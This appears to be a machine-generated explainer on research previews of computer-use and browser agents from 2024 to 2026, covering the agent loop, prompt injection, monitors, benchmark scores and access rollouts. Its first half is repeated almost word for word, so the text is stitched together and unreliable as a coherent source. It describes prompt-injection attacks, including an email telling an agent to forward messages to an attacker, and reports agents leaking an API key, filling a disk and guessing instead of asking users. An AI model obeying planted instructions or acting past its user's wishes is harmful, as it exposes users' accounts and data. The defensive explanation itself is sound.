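# Research previews of computer-use and browser agents, 2024–2026

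## What is a computer-use agent, and what does a research preview of one restrict?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its ordinary interface, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser, where it may read a page's code as well as its image. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opened a computer-use agent to outside developers in October 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with a browser agent named Operator, and Google tested one called Project Mariner. Such agents usually start as a research preview, an early release that the company calls unfinished and limits by subscription plan, region or number of users. General availability comes later, when every customer on the stated plans can use the product without a waitlist.

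### One task, step by step

OpenAI's system card for Operator (a system card is a developer's published report on safety tests and safeguards) lists ordering groceries among the everyday tasks for such an agent. If a user asks for milk, eggs and rice to be delivered tomorrow, a program that sits between the model and the browser takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to the model with the request. The model uses the screenshot to locate items on the page and choose the next step, then outputs a command in a fixed format, such as a click on the shop's search box. The program carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. This one shows that the search box is active, so the model outputs keystrokes. This repeats through the search results, the basket, the delivery slots and the payment page, until the model sends the user an ordinary message instead of outputting a command.

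Anthropic calls this repetition the "agent loop" in *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for its 2024 release. The loop runs without further input from the user. The developer's program does all the clicking for the model, so the developer chooses which machine it clicks on. Anthropic advised using a container or virtual machine (a sealed-off computer that exists only in software) with as few privileges as possible.

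This loop causes problems that a person would not have. To click, Claude has to count how many pixels to move the cursor, and *Developing a computer use model* describes training it to count accurately as critical. Claude also sees a "flipbook" of screenshots instead of continuous video, so it misses any notice that appears and disappears between two of them (in the grocery case, this could be a warning that the shop has replaced the rice with something else). The 2024 model sometimes assumed that an action had worked, and Anthropic suggested that developers tell it to take a screenshot after every step and check. Operator made errors with long random strings such as API keys, which are passwords for programs, because it nearly always read the characters from the screenshot when it could have copied and pasted them.

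An agent that reads the page's code avoids some of this, because it gets the exact text and the buttons' names. But it may also read text in the code that the browser never displays to the user.

### What the agent can reach

An agent that misunderstands a shopping list spends money on the wrong things, while a chatbot only produces a bad list. The agent works inside the user's accounts, so the shop treats its order as the user's. It also reads whatever strangers have put on the page, from product reviews to advertisements. Some of its actions can't be undone. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations for the 2024 launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording with a click, and they lost all the footage. To address this problem, OpenAI's rules for Operator grade tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. The rules require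 special safeguards for buying a pair of shoes, but not for searching for one.

How much an agent's mistake can affect depends on where the agent runs. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's successor to Operator, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, and the user can take over or stop it at any time. The agent can't reach files on the user's laptop unless the user uploads them, and it can enter only accounts the user signs in to on the remote machine or connects to the agent. The drawback is that live sessions for those accounts are on a company's servers.

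An agent that runs in the user's own browser can use the accounts the user is already signed in to without anyone typing a password. These probably include email, a bank and an employer's systems. If the agent reads a hostile page in one tab, it also has access to the user's mailbox in another.

An agent that controls the whole desktop can also reach local files, stored credentials and often the command line. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) checked some runs of *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of long computer tasks, for harmful side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a code repository to the hosting service GitLab, including an API key in a settings file. In another, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. No attacker was involved in either case. Both happened on test machines. Following Anthropic's advice about virtual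 machines offers roughly the same protection, because the agent controls a whole desktop that holds nothing the developer would mind losing.

### Misaligned users, models and websites

The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) groups risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned", a word people in AI safety usually apply only to models. A misaligned user asks for something harmful, a misaligned model makes a harmful mistake, such as buying the wrong item, and a misaligned website is one that someone has set up to attack the agent. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests, had it ask before consequential actions to catch mistakes, and added a separate model, the prompt-injection monitor, that pauses the agent when it detects a suspected attack on the screen.

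These classes overlap. A hostile website does damage only if it misleads the model, and OpenAI classifies such attacks as model mistakes at one point in the card. The overlap is useful for defence because an agent that a web page has tricked into writing an email should still request the user's confirmation before sending it. This protection is weaker than it sounds, though, because it relies on the tricked model to make that request.

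This attack is called prompt injection. Instructions planted in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, divert it from what its user asked. In a harmless example from OpenAI's card, the user tells Operator to check the email. One message, apparently from the user's own address, links to a survey and asks the assistant to fill it in, which the user had not requested. Operator reports the message and asks whether to proceed. An agent that obeyed the message would have opened the link and started answering. A message telling the agent to forward the last ten emails to an attacker's address would use the same mechanism for theft. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's text as material to read, and has to judge which to obey. Anthropic warned developers in 2024 that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or an image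 even against the user's instructions.

Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It means little without the test conditions. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester could therefore truthfully report either 10% or 65% for the same agent. A fixed list of old attacks is also a much easier test than an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack in response to how the agent or its defences react. Testers also have to decide whether a click on a bad link counts as success, or only the actual loss of data.

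Recall and precision measure how well detectors such as OpenAI's monitor work. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real cases. If there are 100 attacks and a monitor raises 120 alarms, 90 of them correct, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. In ordinary browsing, where almost every page is harmless, most alarms may be false even if the monitor rarely errs. OpenAI also reports recall for Operator's questions to the user, which is how often the agent asked a question when an action called for one.

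### How a preview can be narrow

Before launch, OpenAI had outside testers in twenty countries red team Operator, which means they deliberately tried to make it fail before real attackers could. It told them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so some used mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as its reason for starting with "a limited group of users" whom it could monitor closely. Anthropic judged that it should release computer use while its models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 precautions, a low level on its own scale, so that problems would emerge while the risks were lower.

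The most visible limit is on who can use the preview, which a company can restrict by plan, country, invitation or number of users. The company can also restrict what the agent does. OpenAI blocked some websites and had Operator refuse banking transactions and stock trades, while Anthropic curbed Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social media. A company can also require the user to supervise the agent. Operator was meant to pause for the user's approval, called a confirmation, before making a purchase or sending an email. For sensitive sites such as email services, OpenAI added watch mode, which stops the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

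A company can loosen any of these limits while keeping the others, so a preview open to more people may restrict the agent's actions just as strictly. It can also let customers choose which limits to apply. When Google built computer use into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model in June 2026, it made user confirmation and an automatic stop for suspected prompt injection optional, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

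The label on a release is a poor guide to how many people can use it. Anthropic called its 2024 release a "public beta", and any developer could join through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Asana, Canva, DoorDash and other companies were trying it on launch day. Most of the precautions were advice, such as asking developers to warn their customers and get their consent, so there was no fixed limit on how many people could be exposed. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, began in 2025 as a pilot with 1,000 users. In a pilot like this, the company designs the interface, sets the permissions and can follow up individual complaints, but it learns less about rare events. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing among 1,000 users.

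### How capable the agents were, and are

OSWorld, the usual benchmark for computer-use agents, has 369 tasks in real desktop environments, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of them from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it had more steps. The next-best system completed 7.8%. Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%.

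Current scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision that fixed more than 300 task faults, according to the tracking site gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an agent vendor's copy of the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% as of August 2026. A system from Intelligence Indeed scores higher, at 90.2%, but it may run code as well as click.

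Agents now score above the human range on short tasks, which take a person a median of about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is far harder, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its strict score is the share of tasks that the agent completes in full, and its partial score gives credit for checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8, which The Decoder lists at 83.4% on the older test, completed 20.6% of the new tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, skipped the final check and guessed when they should have asked the user. It traced few of the failures to clumsy clicking. The guessing makes confirmations less reliable, because they depend on the agent knowing when to ask.

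Newer models do better, as the table kept by Steel.dev, which collects results from many sources, showed on 27 November 2026.

| Model | Test | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld, 2024 | 14.9% | n/a | Screenshots only; 22.0% with more steps | Anthropic |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 | 31.3% | n/a | 50 steps | Yutori |
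| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified, October 2025 | 62.9% | n/a | 100 steps | Yutori |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | 86.0% | n/a | 100 steps, one run | Yutori |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's makers | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline subset of tasks | Steel.dev |
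| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |

The rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 is a fair comparison because the test and the step limit were the same. The tasks and the step limit both changed between the 14.9% and 86.0% results, so those two can't be compared fairly. The step limit matters a lot, since Sonnet 4.5 scored only 42.9% when it had 15 steps. I would still be surprised if task repairs and extra steps explained most of a gap that size.

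## What is a computer-use agent, and what does a research preview of one restrict?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its ordinary interface, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser, where it may read a page's code as well as its image. Anthropic, which makes Claude, opened a computer-use agent to outside developers in October 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with a browser agent named Operator, and Google tested its own, called Project Mariner. Such agents usually start in a research preview, an early release that the company calls unfinished and limits by subscription plan, region or number of users. General availability comes later, when every customer on the stated plans can use the product without a waitlist.

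### One task, step by step

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a developer's report on safety tests and safeguards, lists ordering groceries among other everyday tasks. Suppose a user asks for milk, eggs and rice to arrive tomorrow. A program between the model and the browser takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to the model with the request. The model uses the screenshot to work out where things are and what to do next, then replies with a command in a fixed format, such as a click on the shop's search box. The program carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. This shows that the search box is active, so the model replies with keystrokes. The exchange repeats through the search results, basket, delivery slots and payment page until the model sends the user an ordinary message instead of a command.

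In *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for its 2024 release, Anthropic calls this repetition the "agent loop". The loop runs without further input from the user. The developer's program does the clicking, not the model, so the developer chooses which machine the agent uses. Anthropic advised using a container or virtual machine (a sealed-off computer that exists only in software) with as few privileges as possible.

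This loop causes problems that a person would not have. To click, Claude has to count how many pixels the cursor must travel, and in *Developing a computer use model* Anthropic described training it to count accurately as critical. Claude also sees a "flipbook" of screenshots rather than video, so it misses a notice that appears only between two of them (in the grocery case, perhaps a warning that the shop has replaced the rice with something else). The 2024 model sometimes assumed that an action had worked, and Anthropic suggested that developers tell it to take a screenshot after every step and check. Operator made errors with long random strings such as API keys, which are passwords for programs, because it nearly always read the characters from the screenshot when it could have copied and pasted them.

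An agent that reads the page's code avoids some of this, because it gets the exact text and the names of the buttons. But the code can also contain text that the browser never displays, so the agent may read words that its user cannot see.

### What the agent can reach

An agent that misunderstands a shopping list can spend money on the wrong things, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad list. The agent works inside the user's own accounts, so the shop treats its order as the user's. It also reads whatever strangers have put on the page, from product reviews to advertisements. Some of its actions can't be undone. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations for the 2024 launch, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and they lost all the footage. For Operator, OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse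 them. Its rules require special safeguards for buying a pair of shoes but not for searching for one.

Where an agent runs affects how far a mistake can spread. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's successor to Operator, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and the user can take over or stop it at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. The agent can't access files on the user's laptop unless the user uploads them, and it can enter only accounts that the user connects to it or signs in to on the virtual computer. The drawback is that live sessions for those accounts are then on OpenAI's servers.

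An agent in the user's own browser, by contrast, inherits the user's signed-in sessions, probably including email, a bank and an employer's systems, without anyone typing a password. An agent that reads a hostile page in one tab can therefore also reach the user's mailbox in another.

An agent that controls the whole desktop can also reach local files, stored credentials and often the command line. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of long computer tasks, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) checked some of their runs for harmful side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a code repository to the hosting service GitLab, including an API key stored in a settings file. In another, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. No attacker was involved in either case. Both happened on test machines, and following Anthropic's advice about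 virtual machines gives roughly the same protection, because the agent then controls a desktop that holds nothing the developer would mind losing.

### Misaligned users, models and websites

OpenAI sorted the dangers of Operator by whether the user, the model, or the website is "misaligned". A misaligned user asks for something harmful, a misaligned model makes a harmful mistake, such as buying the wrong item, and a misaligned website is one that someone has set up to attack the agent. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests, had it ask before consequential actions to catch mistakes, and added a separate model, the prompt-injection monitor, that pauses the agent when it detects a suspected attack on the screen.

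These classes overlap. A hostile website does damage only if it tricks the model, and at one point in the card OpenAI classifies such attacks as model mistakes. The overlap helps with defence, since an agent that a web page has tricked into writing an email should still ask the user before sending it. But the tricked model is also the one that has to ask, which weakens this protection.

This attack is called prompt injection. Instructions planted in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, divert it from what its user asked. In a harmless example from OpenAI's card, the user told Operator to check the email, and one message, apparently from the user's own address, asked the assistant to fill in a linked survey. Operator reported the message and asked whether to proceed. An attacker could use the same method to steal data, with an email that tells the agent to forward the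 last ten messages to the attacker's address. The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's text as material to read, and has to judge which to obey. Anthropic warned developers in 2024 that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It means little without the test conditions. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a tester could honestly report either 10% or 65% for the same agent. The rate also depends on which attacks are used. A fixed list of old attacks is a much easier test than an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack in response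 to how the agent or its defences react. Testers also have to decide whether a click on a bad link counts as success, or only the actual loss of data.

For a detector such as OpenAI's monitor, recall is the share of real cases it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If 100 attacks occur and the monitor raises 120 alarms, 90 of them correct, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the sample. In ordinary browsing, where almost every page is harmless, even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes may raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI also reports recall for Operator's questions to the user, which is the share of actions calling for a question where the agent asked one.

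### How a preview can be narrow

Before launching Operator, OpenAI gave it to outside testers in twenty countries for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail before real attackers do. OpenAI told them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so some used mock websites and emails. The company acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as its reason for starting with "a limited group of users" whom it could monitor closely. Anthropic judged that it should release computer use while its models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 precautions, a low level on its own scale, so that problems would surface before the risks grew.

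The most visible limit is on who can use the preview, which a company can restrict by plan, country, invitation or number of users. The company can also restrict what the agent does. OpenAI blocked some websites and had Operator refuse banking transactions and stock trades, while Anthropic limited Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social media. A company can also require the user to supervise the agent. Operator was meant to pause for the user's approval, called a confirmation, before making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, OpenAI added watch mode, which stops the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

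A company can loosen any of these limits and keep the others, so a preview open to more people may be just as strict about what the agent does. The company can also let customers decide which limits to apply. When Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, it made user confirmation and an automatic stop on suspected prompt injection optional, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

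The label on a release is a poor guide to how many people can use it. Anthropic called its 2024 release a "public beta", and any developer could join through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Asana, Canva, DoorDash and other companies were already trying it on launch day. Most of the precautions were advice, such as asking developers to warn their customers and get their consent, so the number of people exposed had no fixed limit. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, began in 2025 as a pilot with 1,000 users. In a pilot of that kind, the company designs the interface, sets the permissions and can follow up individual complaints, but it learns less about rare events. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 users.

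### How capable the agents were, and are

OSWorld, the usual benchmark for computer-use agents, has 369 tasks in real desktop environments, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it had more steps. The next-best system completed 7.8%. Anthropic put human performance at 70–75%.

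Current scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision that fixed more than 300 task faults, according to the tracking site gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an agent vendor's copy of the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% as of August 2026. A system from Intelligence Indeed scores 90.2%, but it may run code as well as click.

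Agents now score above the human range on short tasks, which take a person a median of about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 is far harder, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its strict score is the share of tasks the agent completes in full, and its partial score gives credit for checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8, which The Decoder lists at 83.4% on the older test, completed 20.6% of the new tasks in full. XLANG Lab traced few of the failures to clumsy clicking and found that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, skipped the final check and guessed when they should have asked the user. Such guessing weakens confirmations, which rely on the agent knowing when to ask.

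Newer models do better. The OSWorld 2.0 rows below for models after Opus 4.8 come from Steel.dev's leaderboard of results collected from many sources, as of 27 November 2026.

| Model | Test | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld, October 2024 | 14.9% | n/a | Screenshots only; 22.0% with more steps | Anthropic |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 | 31.3% | n/a | 50 steps | Yutori |
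| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified, October 2025 | 62.9% | n/a | 100 steps | Yutori |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | 86.0% | n/a | 100 steps | Yutori |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's makers | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, offline subset of tasks | Steel.dev |
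| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |

Sonnet 4.5's score can fairly be compared with Fable 5's higher score because the test and step limit were the same. The tasks changed between the 14.9% and 86.0% results, and the step limit may have changed too, so comparing those two directly isn't fair. The step limit can affect scores considerably, and Sonnet 4.5 scored only 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps. Still, repairs to the tasks and extra steps probably explain only part of the gap between 14.9% and 86.0%.

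Scores on OSWorld 2.0 vary even for the same model. Opus 5 has a partial score of 68.3% in Snorkel's run, 70.6% in Anthropic's, and apparently 75.4% in a later Anthropic table that Tabbit reproduces. Systems also use different tools. The one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) issues shell commands as well as clicks, while most of the official baselines work through the screen. None of the partial scores can be compared with a pass rate from the older test.

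All these figures describe the state of the computer when the agent stops. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also scores the steps the agent takes to get there, by splitting more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Opus 5 scored 75.7% by that measure, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The intermediate steps matter to someone who has given an agent access to a real mailbox. Steel.dev's leaderboard did not yet list the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 (released by Anthropic on 9 November 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (released by OpenAI on 17 November).

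## Who got access to which agents, and when did access widen?

OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser all began as previews. Only Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, has become generally available under its own name. Google and OpenAI closed the other three and moved their features into other products.

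The months in the table run from each product's first release to the widest access it reached under its own name. The last four rows are less certain because they rely on commonly reported launch dates and may omit later changes.

| Product | First release | First users | Each widening | Months to widest access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | 22 October 2024 | Any developer, on three platforms | None; open from the first day | 0 | Launched as a beta; general release unconfirmed |
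| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Trusted testers | May 2025: US subscribers to Google AI Ultra | 5 | Closed 4 May 2026; absorbed into Gemini products |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | By 21 February 2025: Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and others; 13 March 2025: the rest of Europe | Under 2 | Closed after July 2025, exact day unconfirmed; absorbed into ChatGPT agent |
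| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team, outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland | 8 August 2025: Enterprise and Edu; later: all supported countries | Unconfirmed | Closed; replaced by ChatGPT Work |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 16 September 2025: 10,000 Max subscribers; 29 September: the rest of the Max waitlist; 24 November: all Max subscribers; 18 December: all paid plans, in beta; by late August 2026: general availability | 4 to all paid plans; 11–12 to general availability | Generally available on paid plans |
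| Atlas agent mode | 21 October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business, on macOS | None confirmed | 0 | Closed 9 August 2026; absorbed into ChatGPT |
| Amazon Nova Act | 31 March 2025 | Developers in the US | 2 December 2025: general availability through Amazon Web Services | 8 | Generally available |
| Perplexity Comet | 9 July 2025 | Perplexity Max subscribers and some people on a waitlist | 2 October 2025: free to everyone | 3 | Free, as far as is known |
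| Gemini's computer-use model | 7 October 2025 | Developers, through Google's API | June 2026: also built into Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | Feature continues in Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Chrome auto browse | 28 January 2026 | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra | None confirmed | n/a | Later changes unconfirmed |

### Computer use and Project Mariner

Anthropic opened computer use to every developer at once on 22 October 2024, which left it almost no access to widen later. It said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback, called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks. Users had to set up the program that does the clicking, which probably kept most ordinary people away. Some people would have encountered the agent only through another company's product, such as a feature Replit was using it to develop, which checks apps while customers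 build them.

Google first showed Project Mariner in December 2024 and gave access only to trusted testers. In May 2025 it opened the agent to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, which is the widest access confirmed under the Mariner name. Google also announced an update that let the agent perform up to ten tasks at a time, according to The Verge's *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (2026). The group of users stayed fairly small, but each user could do much more with the agent, and running several tasks at once made each one harder to monitor closely.

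### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to Pro subscribers in the United States, on a website separate from ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it planned to extend access to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". It did not set a date or specify what test results would suffice.

OpenAI widened access by country first. By 21 February, Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and some other countries could use Operator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). OpenAI opened the preview to adults in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein on 13 March. Everyone still needed the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI could now see Operator used on more websites and in more languages,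 but only by people willing to pay that price, who may use an agent differently from people on cheaper plans.

Operator never reached the cheaper plans under its own name. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, a ChatGPT tool for analysing and summarising information. The idea came partly from the preview, during which OpenAI noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Operator couldn't write detailed reports, and deep research couldn't get into websites that required a login.

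Pro users were due to get ChatGPT agent by the end of launch day, and Plus and Team users over the following days. Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait again, though OpenAI later listed the agent as available in all its supported countries. OpenAI said at launch that the wider audience and the agent's extra tools made its overall risk higher than Operator's, even with stronger safeguards.

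These dates make access look broader than it was. OpenAI allowed Pro users 400 messages a month and Plus users 40. Only the initial request for each task counted towards the limit, so a Plus user could start little more than one task a day on average. According to OpenAI's help page, the agent was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, so employees could use it only after the workspace's owner turned it on. Many of them probably got access well after 8 August, or never did. Users on the free plan never had access.

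### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic widened access to its browser extension in smaller steps and published user numbers for the first two. The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, a high-priced individual plan. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It said it would expand access as it developed stronger safety measures, but first wanted to bring the success rate of test attacks much closer to zero.

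The Claude in Chrome preview grew from 1,000 to 10,000 users in three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date that expansion to 16 September and the admission of the rest of the Max waitlist to 29 September. A larger group makes a rare fault much easier to find. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 users, compared with about 10% among 1,000. If everyone had used the extension daily, the 13-day stage with 10,000 users would have produced 130,000 user-days, compared with 21,000 in the first three weeks.

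All Max subscribers could use the extension from 24 November, when Anthropic reclassified it from a research preview to a beta. Anthropic said better resistance to prompt injection had informed this decision, but warned that no browser agent was immune. On 18 December it extended the beta to every paid plan, including Pro, Team and Enterprise. The release notes for the September and December expansions list new features but no safety reason for widening access.

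Meanwhile, the extension kept changing. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 the default model on 29 September, replaced it with the faster Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, and let users choose between three models from 24 November. The agent could work across several tabs from late September. From November, users could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. A subscriber who joined in December was using a different agent from the one the first 1,000 people tried, often with less supervision. This makes it hard to use the early pilot as evidence about the later product, since any increase in complaints could have come from the new users, the change of model or the reduced supervision.

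Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in 2026. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is undated but includes tests of Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. By late August, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* listed the extension for the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, so the general release came about eleven or twelve months after the pilot began. Every paid plan had been in the beta since December, so the release gave no new group of existing subscribers access. It did let Claude act without the user's approval for every step, while a separate classifier checked each action. Anthropic said its defences against prompt injection made it confident enough to make the release.

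Anthropic has also connected the extension to Claude Cowork, its agent for longer work, so a task that starts in a browser tab can continue in the desktop, web or mobile app. Although the extension is generally available, Max and Team subscribers got this feature first, and Pro users were to follow over several weeks, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. On Enterprise plans, an owner has to switch it on.

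### Atlas

OpenAI released the Atlas browser for macOS on 21 October 2025 to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users worldwide, and in beta to Business users. Agent mode was a preview available only to Plus, Pro and Business users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. Parents could turn it off for their children.

Anthropic started Claude for Chrome with 1,000 users, and eight weeks later OpenAI opened agent mode in Atlas to three whole plans, even though both agents worked in the user's own browser and could use the accounts the user was signed in to. OpenAI had more experience by then, from Operator and ChatGPT agent, although both ran on its own remote machines. It also let Atlas users run the agent logged out of their accounts.

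The release notes up to 10 March 2026 don't record agent mode being added to any more subscription plans. In February, OpenAI made the agent more persistent with tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. It also improved the switch between chat and agent mode, because some users had been sending ordinary chat messages to the agent by accident. Plan lists and user counts would not show this accidental use.

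### Amazon, Perplexity and Google's later agents

Amazon released Nova Act, a kit for building browser agents, to developers as a research preview in March 2025. The preview ended in December, when Amazon made the kit generally available through its cloud business. Anthropic's computer use was also a research preview for developers, but it had no definite end.

Perplexity, an AI search company, widened access to a consumer product the most. In July 2025, it offered Comet, a browser with an assistant that can act on web pages, to Max subscribers and some people on a waitlist. Less than three months later, in October, it made Comet free to everyone. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic agents covered here reached users who didn't pay.

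Google released its computer-use model to developers as a public preview in October 2025, then built the capability into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. For consumers, it added auto browse to Chrome in January 2026. Access at launch included US subscribers to AI Pro, a cheaper plan than Ultra, so auto browse started with a wider group than Mariner is known to have reached.

### How long widening took

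The months in the table don't measure how cautious the companies were. Atlas agent mode and the API products are listed at zero because the companies opened them to their full audience on the first day. Operator is listed at under two months, but in that time OpenAI only added countries.

Subscribers on ordinary paid plans waited longer for some agents than for others. ChatGPT Plus users waited almost six months for Operator's capabilities, from 23 January to 17 July 2025, when they got them in ChatGPT agent. Claude Pro users waited just under four months for Claude in Chrome. OpenAI's second browser agent, Atlas agent mode, was available to Plus users on a Mac from launch. Mariner required Google's most expensive plan throughout its confirmed history.

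User counts would measure access better, but OpenAI and Google described their groups by plan and country, so nobody outside the companies can work out how many people a fault in Operator or Mariner might have affected. The only firm counts for these previews are the 1,000 and 10,000 users of Claude in Chrome, both from its first five weeks.

Claude in Chrome and Nova Act became generally available, and Comet effectively did too when Perplexity made it free. Operator was discontinued, but its abilities reached a wider public. Mariner and Atlas ended in much the same way, with their features absorbed into Gemini and ChatGPT respectively.

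### Why Google and OpenAI closed their agents

Google closed Project Mariner on 4 May 2026 and gave almost no reason. Its notice said that Mariner's "technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which quotes PC Mag. PC Mag added that the closure came without warning. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) presents the closure as part of a change in the competition over agents, with many of Mariner's features moving into the Gemini API and elsewhere. The Verge notes that Google had already spent a year adding those features to other tools. Mariner may have been redundant as a separate product by May 2026, though Google did not say so.

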